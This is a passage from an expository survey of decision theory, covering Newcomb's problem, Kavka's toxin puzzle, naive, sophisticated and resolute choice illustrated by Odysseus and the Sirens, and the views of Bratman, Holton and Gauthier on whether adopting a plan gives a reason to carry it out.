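The philosopher Simon Burgess also does not rely on the claim. He divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered its information. In the first stage, the agent can influence whether the predictor puts the million in the box, and she should commit herself to one-boxing. Once the predictor has its information, she should take both boxes.

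Suppose the predictor interviews her on Monday and fills the box on Wednesday. If she hears about the game on Sunday, she should commit herself to taking one box before the interview. If she hears about it on Tuesday, she is too late, even though the box is still empty, because the predictor has already conducted the interview on which it will base its prediction.

Burgess thinks one-boxing still looks attractive after Monday because the usual figures, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, use evidence that the agent would have only if she performed the act being evaluated. That evidence is hypothetical while she deliberates. Burgess thinks she should use the evidence she actually has, and whatever it suggests about the opaque box, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

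In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) finds that Newcomb's problem has the same gap between reasons for intending and reasons for acting as the toxin puzzle. So on Sunday the agent faces the same obstacle as someone trying to intend to drink the toxin.

On Sunday, Spohn and Burgess both advise her to settle on one box. If she first hears of the problem on Thursday, Burgess tells her to take both, while Spohn tells her to take one if she finds that she was committed to it before Monday. Spohn can add that even a small chance of such a commitment is enough, since the earlier calculation put the threshold at about 0.1%. But that calculation assumed that her decision might have influenced the predictor. Her conclusion on Thursday can't cause her to have been committed on Monday. At most, it is evidence that she was. If she takes one box to get that evidence, she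 is reasoning as an evidential decision theorist, which Spohn wanted to avoid.

Few philosophers would be unprepared on Thursday, because anyone who has read about Newcomb's problem and has not yet been examined by a predictor still has time to follow Burgess's advice for the period before the prediction.

Another argument for one-boxing on Thursday doesn't depend on any earlier commitment. *Two-boxing is irrational* calls an agent "committed" only if she believes she will do something because she has decided to do it, so nobody could be committed before hearing of the boxes. The paper argues that an agent committed to taking both boxes can only be aiming to get more than she *would* have got by taking one. She expects to get $1,000 and thinks one-boxers get a million, so she can't be aiming to get as much money as possible. If she only wants more than nothing, one box would almost certainly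 give her that too.

According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, an aim such as getting more than she otherwise would can justify a two-boxer's act only if, together with her beliefs, it leads to another aim that she can state without the "would". Its example is a businessman who wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. If he thinks the rival would have made $1 million, he has the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. One-boxing would serve any plain aim of the two-boxer's equally well. But she can reject the requirement. For a causal decision theorist, choosing well consists in getting more than she otherwise would, and that needs no further aim to justify it.

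### Does a rational person's psychology tie the choice to the prediction?

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair the part of Spohn's account that Spohn himself thought might be weak. They retell Newcomb's problem as a game show on which an oracle, Cassandra, interviews the contestants before they play and correctly predicts the choices of 99% of them. A working parent takes one box and wins $1 million. A graduate student in philosophy, whom Cassandra asked only about her studies, takes both boxes and wins $1,000.

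Their argument starts from the idea that a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together and fit the evidence she meets. A decision is rational only if her reasons for it fit with the rest, so strictly speaking, a decision in isolation is neither rational nor irrational. They also assume that Cassandra's record isn't luck; if it were, they would take both boxes. She must be noticing signs of a process that will end in the contestant's choice, including signs the contestant can't see in herself. If the choice is rational, it comes from the psychology that Cassandra examined. That psychology is a common cause of the choice and the prediction, so what is in the box is not independent of the choice, and the dominance argument fails.

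Viger and colleagues develop their golf analogy with a player who has strained her shoulder and would like to stop swinging as soon as she hits the ball. Since the end of a swing can't affect a ball in flight, stopping early looks like the dominant option. But a golfer who plans to stop early hits the ball badly. Similarly, a contestant might convince herself that she will take one box, then reason at the last moment that Cassandra must have been convinced too, so she may as well take both. Cassandra can predict this too, and leaves the box empty.

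Viger and colleagues offer Spohn what they call a friendly amendment, which treats a decision as a process running from the interview to the final choice, with the common cause as its first stage. The contestant may change her mind several times along the way. She therefore doesn't need to have already made a decision about a question she has never considered. This is plausible when the interview and the choice belong to a single episode, but less so when the prediction was made long ago. In a footnote, they consider a prediction from the remote past and grant that only the very end of the causal chain would consist of the player's own states of mind. In that case the predictor responded to something that wasn't part of her decision process, and the causal graph is again the one Eells proposed.

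A two-boxer can accept that the contestant's psychology causes both her choice and the prediction, but still ask how much the contestant would get if she acted differently. The philosopher David Lewis held that anyone who took only one box would be $1,000 poorer as a result. Viger and colleagues deny this, saying that if a winning one-boxer had taken both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty. They argue that if she had switched at the last instant, either the prediction would have stayed the same and Cassandra would have been wrong, contrary to her stated accuracy, or the prediction would have changed and the million would not have been there. This argument works only if the predictor is perfect, because a single mistake is consistent with being right 99% of the time.

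Viger and colleagues also say that a last-instant switch would be irrational because it wouldn't fit the contestant's history. But the graduate student's choice does fit her history. Coherence requires only that both contestants continue as they began, so it doesn't favour one box over two. To favour one box, Viger and colleagues need the further claim that the rational course is whatever reliably brings in the most money, and two-boxers reject this for games that reward irrationality.

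The golf analogy has a similar gap. A golfer settles on the whole swing before she hits the ball, so she is like an agent who hears about the boxes in time to decide in advance. The analogy doesn't fit an agent who hears about them too late to do so.

Others doubt that common-cause stories are about Newcomb's problem. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) groups them with games in which the predictor makes its predictions come true by interfering with the agent's decision. It argues that causal decision theory and its rival disagree only where the predictor genuinely predicts. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, agrees with Viger and colleagues that it matters how the predictor makes its prediction, but thinks that taking this into account supports a form of causal decision theory.

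Viger and colleagues recommend taking both boxes if a contestant falls ill and a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed takes her place. The friend should also hope that the contestant was a firm one-boxer. An agent whom the predictor did examine, but who never learns about the predictor, should presumably take both boxes too, because all of these accounts judge a choice by what the agent believes. She believes only that one box contains $1,000 and the other may contain something. A competent predictor would expect her to take both and leave the opaque box empty.

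| | She hears before the prediction | She hears after it | She never hears of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spohn | Decide on one box, then take it | Take one box, if she was committed all along | Take both |
| Burgess | Commit to one box, if the predictor is still gathering information | Take both | Take both |
| Viger and colleagues | Commit to one box and follow through | Take one box | Take both |
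| Schwarz | Bind herself to one box, if she can | Take both, unless she has already bound herself | Take both |

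## Which rule of choice over time does an early decision node express?

An agent who decides tonight to drink the toxin tomorrow has made a plan. Decision theorists had three rules for choosing and keeping plans before Spohn put decisions into his graphs, and the rules give different advice. The story of Odysseus and the Sirens is a good way to tell them apart. (Most of this literature calls him Ulysses.)

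### Three ways past the Sirens

Odysseus makes his first choice on the shore. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, or he can sail unbound. If he is unbound when the song begins, he has a second choice, because he can then sail on or steer for the rocks. On the shore he values the outcomes like this:

- Hearing the song and sailing on, unbound: 100
- Hearing the song from the mast, in ropes: 90
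- Steering for the rocks and drowning: 0

But the song changes what he wants. While it lasts, steering for the rocks is worth 100 to him, sailing on unbound is worth 20, and standing in ropes is worth 10.

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and doesn't ask whether he will stick to it. On the shore, that plan is to sail unbound and keep going. When the song starts, he reconsiders, steers for the rocks, and gets 0 by the values he had on the shore.

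A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want later and drops every plan he expects not to carry out. He foresees that he will steer for the rocks if unbound. His real choice on the shore is therefore between being bound, worth 90, and hitting the rocks, worth 0, so he asks for the ropes.

A *resolute* chooser also foresees how the song will change his preferences. He adopts the best plan anyway and keeps to it because he adopted it. He hears the song and wants to steer for the rocks, but he sails on, which gives him a payoff of 100.

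The economist Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the first two rules to a 1956 article by Robert Strotz about a consumer who plans his spending over time and later departs from the plan. Strotz called the cautious strategy "consistent planning". Peter Hammond named it "sophisticated choice" in 1976 and extended the analysis beyond consumers. His example, a person thinking of trying an addictive drug, has the same structure as the voyage. The person would most like to take the drug for a while and stop before it harms him, but he knows that he won't want to stop once he starts, so if he is a sophisticated chooser he never starts. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice as an alternative in 1990.

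### What each rule gives up

McClennen compared the rules by asking which of four conditions each one satisfies. All four sound reasonable:

- *Simple reduction.* If the agent makes only one choice, at the start, he should rank his plans exactly as he ranks the outcomes they lead to.
- *Agreement of normal and extensive form.* It should make no difference whether a single move at the start settles the whole plan (the "normal form" of the problem) or the agent has to carry the plan out step by step (the "extensive form").
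- *Dynamic consistency.* What the agent chooses at a later point should match the rest of the plan he chose at the start.
- *Separability.* At a later point, the agent should choose as he would if the problem began there.

Odysseus can't satisfy all of these conditions. Suppose his ship had an autopilot that he could set on the shore but not change later. By simple reduction, he should set it to sail past the Sirens and not use the ropes, since that outcome is worth 100. By the second condition, the same plan should be best when he steers the ship himself. Dynamic consistency then requires him to sail on when the song starts. But separability requires him to treat the song as the beginning of a new problem, and in that problem he should steer for the rocks.

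All three rules keep simple reduction, and each gives up one of the others.

| Rule | Result for Odysseus | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | 0 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated choice | 90 | Agreement of normal and extensive form |
| Resolute choice | 100 | Separability |

The sophisticated chooser's violation is the hardest to spot. He would not use the ropes if he had the autopilot, but he asks for them when he has to steer, even though the same outcomes are available in both cases. The resolute chooser chooses the same way in both cases, but he sails past Sirens he would have steered towards if he had simply woken up within earshot of them.

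### Does resolute choice pay?

McClennen's argument for giving up separability is pragmatic. The resolute agent does better by his own standards, and he avoids the loss from using a binding device, which is 10 for Odysseus's ropes.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) explains the argument with a smaller temptation. A woman on her coffee break wants to watch one episode of a television show before going back to work. After the first episode she will want a second, and after the second she will wish she had stopped at one. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and watches nothing. Yet at every point in the afternoon she prefers watching one episode to watching none. She gives up the first episode to avoid the second, which she would not have to do if she were able to stop after one.

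McClennen compares the results of resolute and sophisticated choice using the agent's preferences at each time. Resolute choice has an advantage if its result is better at some times and worse at none. It passes this test for Odysseus, who prefers sailing on unbound to being tied up both on the shore (100 against 90) and during the song (20 against 10). In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper also reports McClennen's point that planning saves scarce resources, which the agent values both when he plans and when he acts.

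The comparison leaves out the option that tempts him. During the song, he values steering for the rocks at 100 and sailing on at 20, so steering for the rocks is then the best plan for the whole voyage. According to *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, this undermines the claim that resolution is best by the agent's own standards, because those standards have changed along with his preferences. He could still care about finding a course that looks acceptable at every time, but if he cared about that enough, he would already prefer to sail on and would have no temptation to resist.

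McClennen's argument may work better as an account of cooperation, in which the earlier Odysseus and the later one each do their part and both gain. The 2017 paper tests this with an example of two farmers. One harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished the job, hoping for help in return. It might be nice to return the favour, but the first farmer never agreed to anything. If the later Odysseus is a separate agent, he didn't agree to the plan either, because he wasn't around when it was made. If he is the same agent, he has changed his mind about a deal he made with himself, and holding him to it would be as odd as insisting on helping a neighbour who had asked for help but then decided he would rather work alone.

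According to the paper, a simpler defense of resisting temptation is that the tempted agent's preferences may misrepresent what he really wants. This is plausible for Odysseus, who wants to get home alive and is temporarily under a spell. In that case, sailing on is the best act by the desires he has had all along, and justifying it requires no special rule about plans.

Piper would separate resolute choice entirely from its pragmatic basis. An agent may then take into account what she would have resolved if she had thought about the matter earlier, a result Piper says McClennen accepts. For someone who first hears of Newcomb's boxes after the prediction, this resembles the advice to act on the commitments she should have made, and it has the same gap.

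Even if Odysseus would do better by being resolute, he may not be capable of it. Spohn uses the game theorists' term "committing power" for the intention not to reopen a decision together with the ability to carry out that intention. He thinks Newcomb's problem requires no committing power, since there is no aversion to overcome, and the toxin puzzle requires some courage. Resisting the Sirens would require superhuman committing power, so he thinks Odysseus is right to use the ropes.

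### Why a plan and a later choice can conflict

People can plan one thing and later choose another for at least three different reasons. The Sirens' song illustrates only one of them, temptation. The toxin puzzle looks similar but involves a different reason.

The first is that *preferences change*. Odysseus knows the same facts on the shore and at sea, and he can steer the ship either way, but how much he wants to reach the Sirens changes.

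The second is that *information arrives*. Often this causes no conflict, because a plan can allow for it. Someone can decide in the morning to take an umbrella only if it rains. Spohn notes that such a plan has to depend on what the agent will know. Someone who has lost his glasses would ideally search the office if they are in the office and the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow that plan because he doesn't know where they are.

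News that an agent fully expected can still upset her plan if her attitude to risk is unusual. Lotito describes an example that McClennen took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Many people have both of these preferences:

- A certain $2,400 over a 33/34 chance of $2,500
- A 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400

Suppose such a person can enter a two-stage game. She has a 66% chance of leaving the first stage with nothing. Otherwise, she goes on to choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Instead of playing, she can take a ticket that pays $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise.

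Before the game starts, she most prefers the plan of gambling in the second stage, since it gives her a 33% chance of $2,500 overall. But if she survives the first stage, she will prefer the certain $2,400. If she is naive, she enters the game planning to gamble, but takes the $2,400 if she survives the first stage. Whether or not she survives, she ends up a dollar worse off than if she had taken the ticket. If she is sophisticated, she takes the ticket. If she is resolute, she enters the game and gambles as planned.

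An agent who maximizes expected utility avoids this problem. If she prefers the certain $2,400 in the second stage, she also prefers a 34% chance of the $2,400 to a 34% chance of the gamble, because multiplying both values by 0.34 doesn't change their order.

The third reason is that *the decision has effects that are over by the time of action*, as in the toxin puzzle. The agent ranks the outcomes the same way in the evening and at noon, always putting money without sickness first, and she needn't learn anything surprising overnight. But her decision can affect the cerebroscope in the evening, and by noon it can't. Newcomb's problem has the same structure for someone who hears about it in advance. With the same preferences throughout, a causal decision theorist would pay for a one-boxing contract before the prediction and refuse it afterwards even if it were free.

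In his research proposal *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, Spohn also keeps these reasons apart. He treats learning and changed desires together, as changes in the agent's point of view, and deals separately with effects that a decision has other than through the act.

An early decision node deals with the third kind of conflict directly, because it gives the decision its own arrow to the cerebroscope or the predictor. It helps much less with the other two. Odysseus, for example, expects to decide again when he hears the song, so by Spohn's own standard he hasn't decided on the shore. A graph in which one decision on the shore governs both the ropes and the steering therefore doesn't describe him.

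New information raises a different difficulty. Suppose the agent decides to drink the toxin and learns the next morning that she is allergic to it. Spohn accepts that an unforeseen fact can make it reasonable to reconsider, but the early graph doesn't show which facts are important enough. It also can't easily represent a plan to drink *unless* her doctor calls. Only a decision may directly cause an act in Spohn's graphs, so the call would have to influence her through another, later decision.

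### The three rules and the glass of toxin

With the earlier figures, the sickness is as bad for her as losing $1,000 and the cerebroscope is right 99% of the time. The order of the three rules is now different.

If the agent is naive, she compares a plan to drink, worth $8,900, with a plan not to drink, worth $100. She decides to drink and sincerely expects to do it. At noon she reconsiders and doesn't drink. Her intention was real when the cerebroscope took its reading, so her expected payoff is $9,900, and she avoids the sickness. Naive choice, the worst rule for Odysseus, is therefore the best one here. But she can't adopt it on purpose, because it works only if she doesn't foresee her change of mind, and the puzzle assumes that she does.

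If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she will not drink at noon. She therefore rules out the plan to drink, keeps the plan not to drink, and can expect $100. This is close to Kavka's argument that she can't form the intention to drink.

If she is resolute, she decides to drink and then drinks, which is worth $8,900 to her.

| Rule | In the evening | At noon | Expected value | Spohn's graph |
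|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Decides to drink | Reconsiders and leaves the glass | $9,900 | Early graph in the evening, late graph at noon |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that she won't drink | Leaves the glass | $100 | Late graph |
| Resolute | Decides to drink | Drinks | $8,900 | Early graph |

No single graph represents naive choice, because Spohn allows only one decision for each act. The naive agent has one picture of her situation in the evening and another at noon.

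In Newcomb's problem, the naive agent decides early to take one box but later takes both. She can expect $991,000 if the predictor detects only her early decision, and $11,000 if it also foresees her change of mind.

The toxin puzzle is a better case for McClennen's pragmatic argument than the voyage. Even at noon, the agent would rather be sick with the money than well without it, so she prefers the resolute result to the sophisticated one at both times. Her preferences haven't shifted, so the objection about shifting standards doesn't apply. Still, at noon she would most like to keep the money without drinking, so the argument is incomplete without a further reason for her to drink, such as one that comes from having adopted the plan.

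Resolute choice and the early graph recommend the same thing, but they are not quite the same theory. In an ordinary decision tree for the toxin puzzle, the cerebroscope's reading comes first, and then the agent drinks or doesn't. As Spohn points out, the branches of a decision tree have no causal meaning, and this tree has no place for the effect of her intention on the reading. Not drinking comes out $1,000 better, as it does with a late decision. Since resolution only makes an agent stick to the best plan, a resolute agent who relied on this tree would adopt the plan not to drink and keep it. For drinking to be part of the best plan, she has to count the effects of having the plan, which the early graph represents with an arrow from the early decision to the cerebroscope.

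The two theories also describe noon differently. McClennen's resolute agent makes a choice at noon, and she violates separability because she chooses differently from how she would if the problem began there. In Spohn's early graph, the agent has no second decision to make at noon, so separability has nothing to apply to. He treats a two-stage problem as if a single move settled it, much as setting his autopilot could for Odysseus. But the agent has no autopilot, and Spohn himself says that, viewed from outside, she always still has a choice at noon.

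### How Spohn fits both rules into one model

In his 2003 paper, Spohn says that his distinction amounts to McClennen's distinction between sophisticated and resolute choice. A sophisticated agent predicts her later acts and does the best she can now, given those predictions. A resolute agent decides on her present and later acts together. Spohn thinks that one kind of model can represent both, and that they differ only in where the decision nodes are.

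For a resolute Odysseus, one decision on the shore governs both the ropes and the steering. He compares 100, 90 and 0, and chooses to sail on unbound. For a sophisticated Odysseus, the decision on the shore governs only the ropes, and a second decision, during the song, governs the steering. He solves this graph backwards, beginning with the last decision:

1. For each state of mind he might be in during the song, he works out what he would do. If he is enchanted, he steers for the rocks. If he keeps his head, he sails on.
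2. He works out how likely each state of mind is. Let *p* be the chance that the song enchants him.
3. He uses these predictions to evaluate the first decision. Sailing unbound is worth (1 − *p*) × 100, and the ropes are worth 90.

He should ask for the ropes if *p* is more than 10%, and Homer's Sirens are much more reliable than that.

Solving a problem backwards doesn't by itself favour sophisticated over resolute choice. Spohn imagines someone who faces Newcomb's problem once a day for a hundred days. With a late decision, she takes both boxes on the last day, the predictor expects this, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so she earns $100,000. With an early decision, taking one box is rational on the last day, and therefore on each earlier day too, so she earns $100 million if the predictor is right every time.

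Spohn lets the agent choose when to decide. She can decide about the toxin now or wait until noon, and he says she should do whichever has the higher expected utility. She should therefore also choose rationally whether to be sophisticated or resolute. In the toxin puzzle, this favours deciding early.

By the same comparison, Odysseus should decide early, since 100 is more than 90. Spohn avoids this result by pointing out that no human will is strong enough to keep to such a decision. That is surely right, but it means that whoever draws the graph must already know how much committing power Odysseus has. Spohn admits that the threshold at which a temptation excuses giving in is vague and perhaps partly a matter of convention.

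### The search for a general rule

Solving later decisions backwards works well enough for these examples, but Spohn didn't think it was the right rule in general. An agent may expect her beliefs and desires to change, for better or worse, but sophisticated choice treats every later decision only as something to predict. Spohn had already argued in *Strategic Rationality* that a rational strategy should take into account which future decision situations are superior and which inferior. He left the general rule open in the 2003 paper, and in 2012 he still thought nobody knew it.

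By the time of the research proposal, Spohn believed he had found a way forward. He objects that existing rules divide a person into stages that each pursue their own interests, which he finds "very strange". He thinks people try to combine the points of view they might have into one by ranking the points of view themselves, and that doing so is an important part of rationality. Learning and education usually lead to a better point of view, while forgetting, addiction and brainwashing lead to a worse one. Aging can do either. The ranking is the agent's own, and Spohn doesn't claim that it is objective.

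For example, a man who finds wine boring may expect that a tasting course would make him love it. If he judges the course by his present tastes, he will see only that it would cost him a lot of money in years to come. If he regards the point of view he would have after the course as better, he has a reason to take it and let his later self choose the wine. Odysseus ranks his enchanted point of view below his present one, so he has a reason to stop his enchanted self from steering the ship.

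According to the DFG, a German research funding agency, one of Spohn's projects aims to bring sophisticated choice, precommitment, self-control and resolute choice into one account. In his 2025 paper on reflective choice, Spohn argues that neither sophisticated choice nor simply picking the best strategy can deal adequately with changes in beliefs and preferences. He proposes a decision rule that also uses the agent's assessment of how favourable the expected changes are.

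Ranking points of view helps explain why Odysseus should trust his judgment on the shore, but it may not settle what he should do once the song begins. If the ranking is his own, the song could change it too, and he might come to think that he sees clearly for the first time. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* makes a similar point about strategies for resisting temptation, which a tempted agent can reject along with the acts they recommend. Odysseus can still use his ranking on the shore to justify the ropes, but it is less clear that he could use it at sea to justify sailing on without them.

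The ranking is even less help to the agent in the toxin puzzle. At noon she is sober and well informed, and she wants what she wanted the night before, so she has no grounds for calling either point of view inferior. If she ought to drink the toxin, the reason has to come from the decision she has already made.

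## Does having adopted a plan give a reason to carry it out?

Philosophers of action disagree about whether the agent's decision the night before could give her a reason to drink the toxin. Such a reason would be what Levy calls "backward-looking", since it would depend on a past event, as the reason to keep a promise does.

Kavka thinks it couldn't, because her reasons for acting limit what she can intend, just as her evidence limits what she can believe. Her reasons for intending to drink aren't reasons for drinking, so she must act irrationally, fail to form the intention that would serve her best, or make a mistake about her situation. In his story, the agent tries the last of these. She hopes to find that earlier winners were the people who drank, but her nephew, a private investigator, discovers that nobody has received the offer before.

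Authors also disagree about what stops her from intending to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes those who blame her lack of reasons from those who blame her beliefs. The second group argues that nobody can intend to do something she doesn't expect even to try. The difference would matter to someone who has always done what she decided to do. Her record might be enough to overcome the obstacle if it lies in her beliefs, but if it lies in her lack of reasons, she also needs to be persuaded that drinking is rational. Levy calls arguing for this the "Rationalist Solution", and thinks it is the most popular approach to the puzzle among philosophers. It requires an account of how a plan can affect what it is rational to do later.

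### What plans are for

*Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) uses a trip to Paris to summarize the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account of why people make plans and keep them. Someone who intends to go to Paris has settled that she is going, but not how. She chooses the details later, first the train and then the 9.15 departure. Her intention leads her to look for ways to get there and to avoid conflicting plans. If she means to hear a concert in Paris that evening, she doesn't also plan to see a film in Amsterdam. Because she has settled on going, other people can make arrangements that depend on her being there.

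She would lose these benefits if she asked herself every hour whether to go. Bratman therefore holds that rational plans are *stable*, meaning that a person who has made one isn't disposed to reconsider it unless something unforeseen happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it.

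This pressure can matter when preferences don't settle what to do. The encyclopedia uses John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are so different that neither is better, but they aren't equally good. Abraham can reasonably set out for the mountain, and he can reasonably turn back when he reaches its foot. But turning back there is clearly worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged the trust between father and son. He would have avoided that result if he had stuck to either plan.

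When an agent's preferences go against her plan, Bratman asks how she will see her choice afterward. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", a man attached to a device that runs an electric current through his body. Once a week he may turn the current up by one of 1,000 steps, each too small to feel, and receive $10,000. He can never permanently turn it down. He always prefers one more step to stopping, but if he keeps going he will end up in excruciating pain, so he should choose a stopping point in advance. When he reaches it he will want to take another step, but if he gives in every time, he will regret it. Bratman's "no-regret condition" therefore supports keeping to the plan, although he allows that regret can sometimes be misguided.

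The condition gives no such support to drinking the toxin. If the agent drinks it, she will regret it all afternoon, whereas if she doesn't, she will feel well, have the money and regret nothing. She can see this the night before, and Levy reads Bratman as sympathetic to Kavka's argument that she can't form the intention to drink. Levy also reports that Bratman thinks she has a good reason to *cause* herself to have the intention, as a hypnotist might, but doesn't think this is a reason to intend to drink.

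Someone who favours drinking the toxin could object that nothing unforeseen happens overnight, so the stability of the agent's plan should be enough to lead her to drink. But Bratman thinks an agent should stick to a plan in this way only when there is no problem with it. A plan to make herself sick for money she will already have by then has a problem from the start.

### When should a person refuse to reconsider?

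Richard Holton, another philosopher of action, uses the term "resolutions" for intentions that people form to withstand temptations they foresee. Someone who resolves in the evening to go running at six the next morning knows that she will want to stay in bed. If she reconsiders when the alarm goes off, she will probably decide to stay in bed, so her best chance of going running is not to reconsider.

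It can be rational to leave a question closed even when reopening it would do no harm on that occasion. Thinking takes time, and people often judge badly when they are tempted, so a habit of leaving such questions alone may work better than reopening them. Levy notes that Bratman compares his own account of unreflective reconsideration to rule-utilitarianism, which judges acts by whether they follow the rules with the best results overall. The comparison invites the familiar objection that a person has no reason to follow a rule when she can see that breaking it would be better this time.

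The runner can say that she won't reconsider her plan because she doesn't trust her judgment at six in the morning. The self-torturer can say that this step looks exactly like all the others, and he knows where they lead. The agent with the toxin can give neither reason. She is wide awake at noon, faces the choice only once, and can see in a second that she would be better off not drinking the toxin. Her only remaining reason not to reconsider is that being someone who wouldn't reconsider enabled her to win the money, and she has already won it.

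Levy lists Holton both among the philosophers who defend drinking and among those who accept that a rational course of action can include an irrational act. These positions may be compatible, because refusing to reconsider could be rational for her even if, on reconsidering, she ought not to drink. But her reason for drinking would then be fragile, since she might lose it if someone asked her at noon whether she was sure.

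### How Gauthier compares whole courses of action

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier holds that she can reconsider whether to drink when the time comes and still correctly conclude that she should.

He begins with two farmers, in a story adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has been helped he will gain nothing by returning the favour. He is also a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will persuade his neighbour. If he judges every act by its own consequences, he knows that he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely say that he will, and he has to harvest alone.

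Gauthier denies that the farmer has done as well as a rational person in his position could, because being rational doesn't limit what someone can do in the way that being weak does. The farmer can return the help, and would if he had sufficient reason. Gauthier therefore proposes to judge ways of deliberating first and individual acts second. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, taking into account the acts it makes possible as well as those it recommends. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

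An agent who has made a commitment then deliberates in three steps:

1. She sets aside any act that she couldn't have intended when she made the commitment. (Someone can buy a ticket to Boston without intending to use it, so buying the ticket doesn't rule out staying at home. But nobody can sincerely assure a neighbour of help while intending not to give it.)
2. She finds the best of the remaining acts.
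3. She checks that this act will leave her better off than she would have expected to be without the commitment. If it won't, she may do whatever now has the best results.

The farmer should help his neighbour, because he will still be better off than if he had harvested alone. For the same reason, the agent should drink the toxin. Gauthier and Bratman make different comparisons. In Bratman's test, the agent looks back in the afternoon and regrets drinking. In Gauthier's, she has nothing to regret, because she compares that afternoon with the one she would have had if she had never formed the plan, in which she would have been healthy but $10,000 poorer.

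Gauthier also argues from a binding device. Suppose the agent could have herself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the person offering the money accepted this as showing that she intended to drink, the money would be well worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Gauthier infers that it would be better still to make up her mind to drink and skip the miserable night. An objector can agree that this would be best, if she could do it, but still call drinking irrational because, unlike being tied up, making up her mind leaves her with a choice in the morning. Gauthier complains that this view would require a rational agent to find a way around her own rationality.

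### What if a threat fails?

In the third step, Gauthier changed his mind. His earlier papers on deterrence had defended a simpler rule, that if it was rational to form an intention, it is rational to carry it out when the situation the agent planned for arises. So if a country has rationally threatened to retaliate against an attack, it should retaliate when the attack comes, even if retaliating now does nothing but harm. In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), David Lewis wrote that he disagreed with only one small but vital part of Gauthier's argument, the step from the rationality of forming the intention to the rationality of acting on it.

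In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) illustrates the problem with two people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he manages to become one. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A principle that Gauthier once held implies that it is rational to ignore this threat too, even though both will die. Parfit reports that Gauthier accepted this conclusion before he revised his view.

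In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier tests the revised view on another pair of farmers, who share a lane to the public road. The neighbour at the far end decides to stop helping maintain the shared part, because he expects the other farmer to maintain it alone. The other farmer sincerely threatens to let the lane go to ruin, but the neighbour stops helping anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave the farmer without a usable lane, which he considers worse than maintaining it alone, as he would be doing if he had never made the threat. So under the third step he is no longer bound by the threat, and he should back down.

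| Commitment | If the agent keeps it | If the agent breaks it | If the agent had never made it | Gauthier's revised verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To drink the toxin, after being paid | $10,000 and sick | $10,000 and well | Almost certainly no money, but well | Drink |
| To return help with the harvest | Gets help and gives it | Gets help for nothing | Harvests alone | Help |
| To let the lane go to ruin | No usable lane | Maintains it alone | Maintains it alone | Back down |

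People want to end up having to keep their assurances, but they hope never to have to carry out their threats. By the time the first farmer has to help his neighbour, he has already received the help he wanted. MacIntosh (2022) summarizes the revised rule as forbidding people to act on an intention that they expect to make their lives worse than if they had never had it. It is then irrational to form such an intention, so a farmer who knows he would back down can't sincerely make a threat.

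The revised rule also excludes some useful assurances. In an example of Gauthier's, the value of exchanging help depends on luck. The first farmer has an 80% chance of being lucky, in which case the exchange is worth 8 to him. Otherwise it is worth 0. Its expected value is 6.4 and harvesting alone is worth only 5, so he would like to promise his help unconditionally. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so he can only sincerely offer to help *if he is lucky*. For the neighbour, receiving help is worth 10, being let down is worth 0, and harvesting alone is worth 9. The conditional offer has an expected value of only 8 to him, so he turns it down.

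The agent in the toxin puzzle has a similar difficulty because the cerebroscope is occasionally wrong. Suppose it fails to detect her intention and she finds out in the morning that she hasn't been paid. Drinking would leave her worse off than if she had never intended to drink, so under the revised rule she should not drink. The most she can intend is therefore to drink if she is paid. If the scientist accepts this, the conditional intention is worth 0.99 × ($10,000 − $1,000), or $8,910, on the earlier figures. If the scientist insists on an unconditional intention, she faces Kavka's puzzle again.

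Gauthier can still justify some of these commitments by considering policies. A firm might threaten to retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating could lose money on one occasion, but the firm should do it if it is still better off than it would have been without the policy. A farmer who regularly exchanged unconditional assurances could accept an unlucky harvest for the same reason. The agent with the toxin could reason this way only if her intention belonged to some wider policy.

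Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring a disaster on the person who made it that outweighs everything she gained from her policy. A rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even if making it is her best chance of avoiding some other misfortune. So on Gauthier's view, too, being rational sometimes prevents people from doing what would serve them best. He admits this and concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that someone's life will go best as judged from every point in time. But his main complaint against the objector was that the objector's kind of rationality defeats itself, and he can now claim only that his own does so less often.

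### Can a reason for intending become a reason for acting?

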